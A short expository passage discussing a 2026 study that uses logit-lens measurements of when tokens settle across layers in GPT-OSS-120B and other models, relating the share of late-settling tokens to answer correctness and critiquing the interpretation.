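Averages over whole answers can also hide differences between tokens. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured the first layer at which each token's logit-lens prediction comes close to the final one. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, function words such as "and" often reached this point in fairly early layers, while tokens after "+" or "=" and the answer itself reached it late. The answer "13" reached it earlier when the model repeated the number, as one would expect if the model had already computed it. The measure doesn't check whether the prediction stays close in later layers, so even a brief resemblance to the final prediction counts.

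Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. They tested eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science problems, with 25 responses per question. Responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation came from only five groups of responses, and two of the 32 correlations were negative.

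This doesn't show that harder questions need later layers. Models answer harder questions less accurately, so if difficulty were the main cause of late settling, one might expect a negative correlation. The share may partly reflect writing style, because a response with more symbols and fewer function words would score higher. Chen and colleagues also used the share to choose which responses to include in a vote on the final answer. On one set of contest problems, calculating the share from the first 50 tokens of each response worked about as well as using the whole response (94.7 against 94.0 per cent correct). Those tokens probably contain little of the difficult mathematics, so the share must reflect something other than the depth of the hardest steps.
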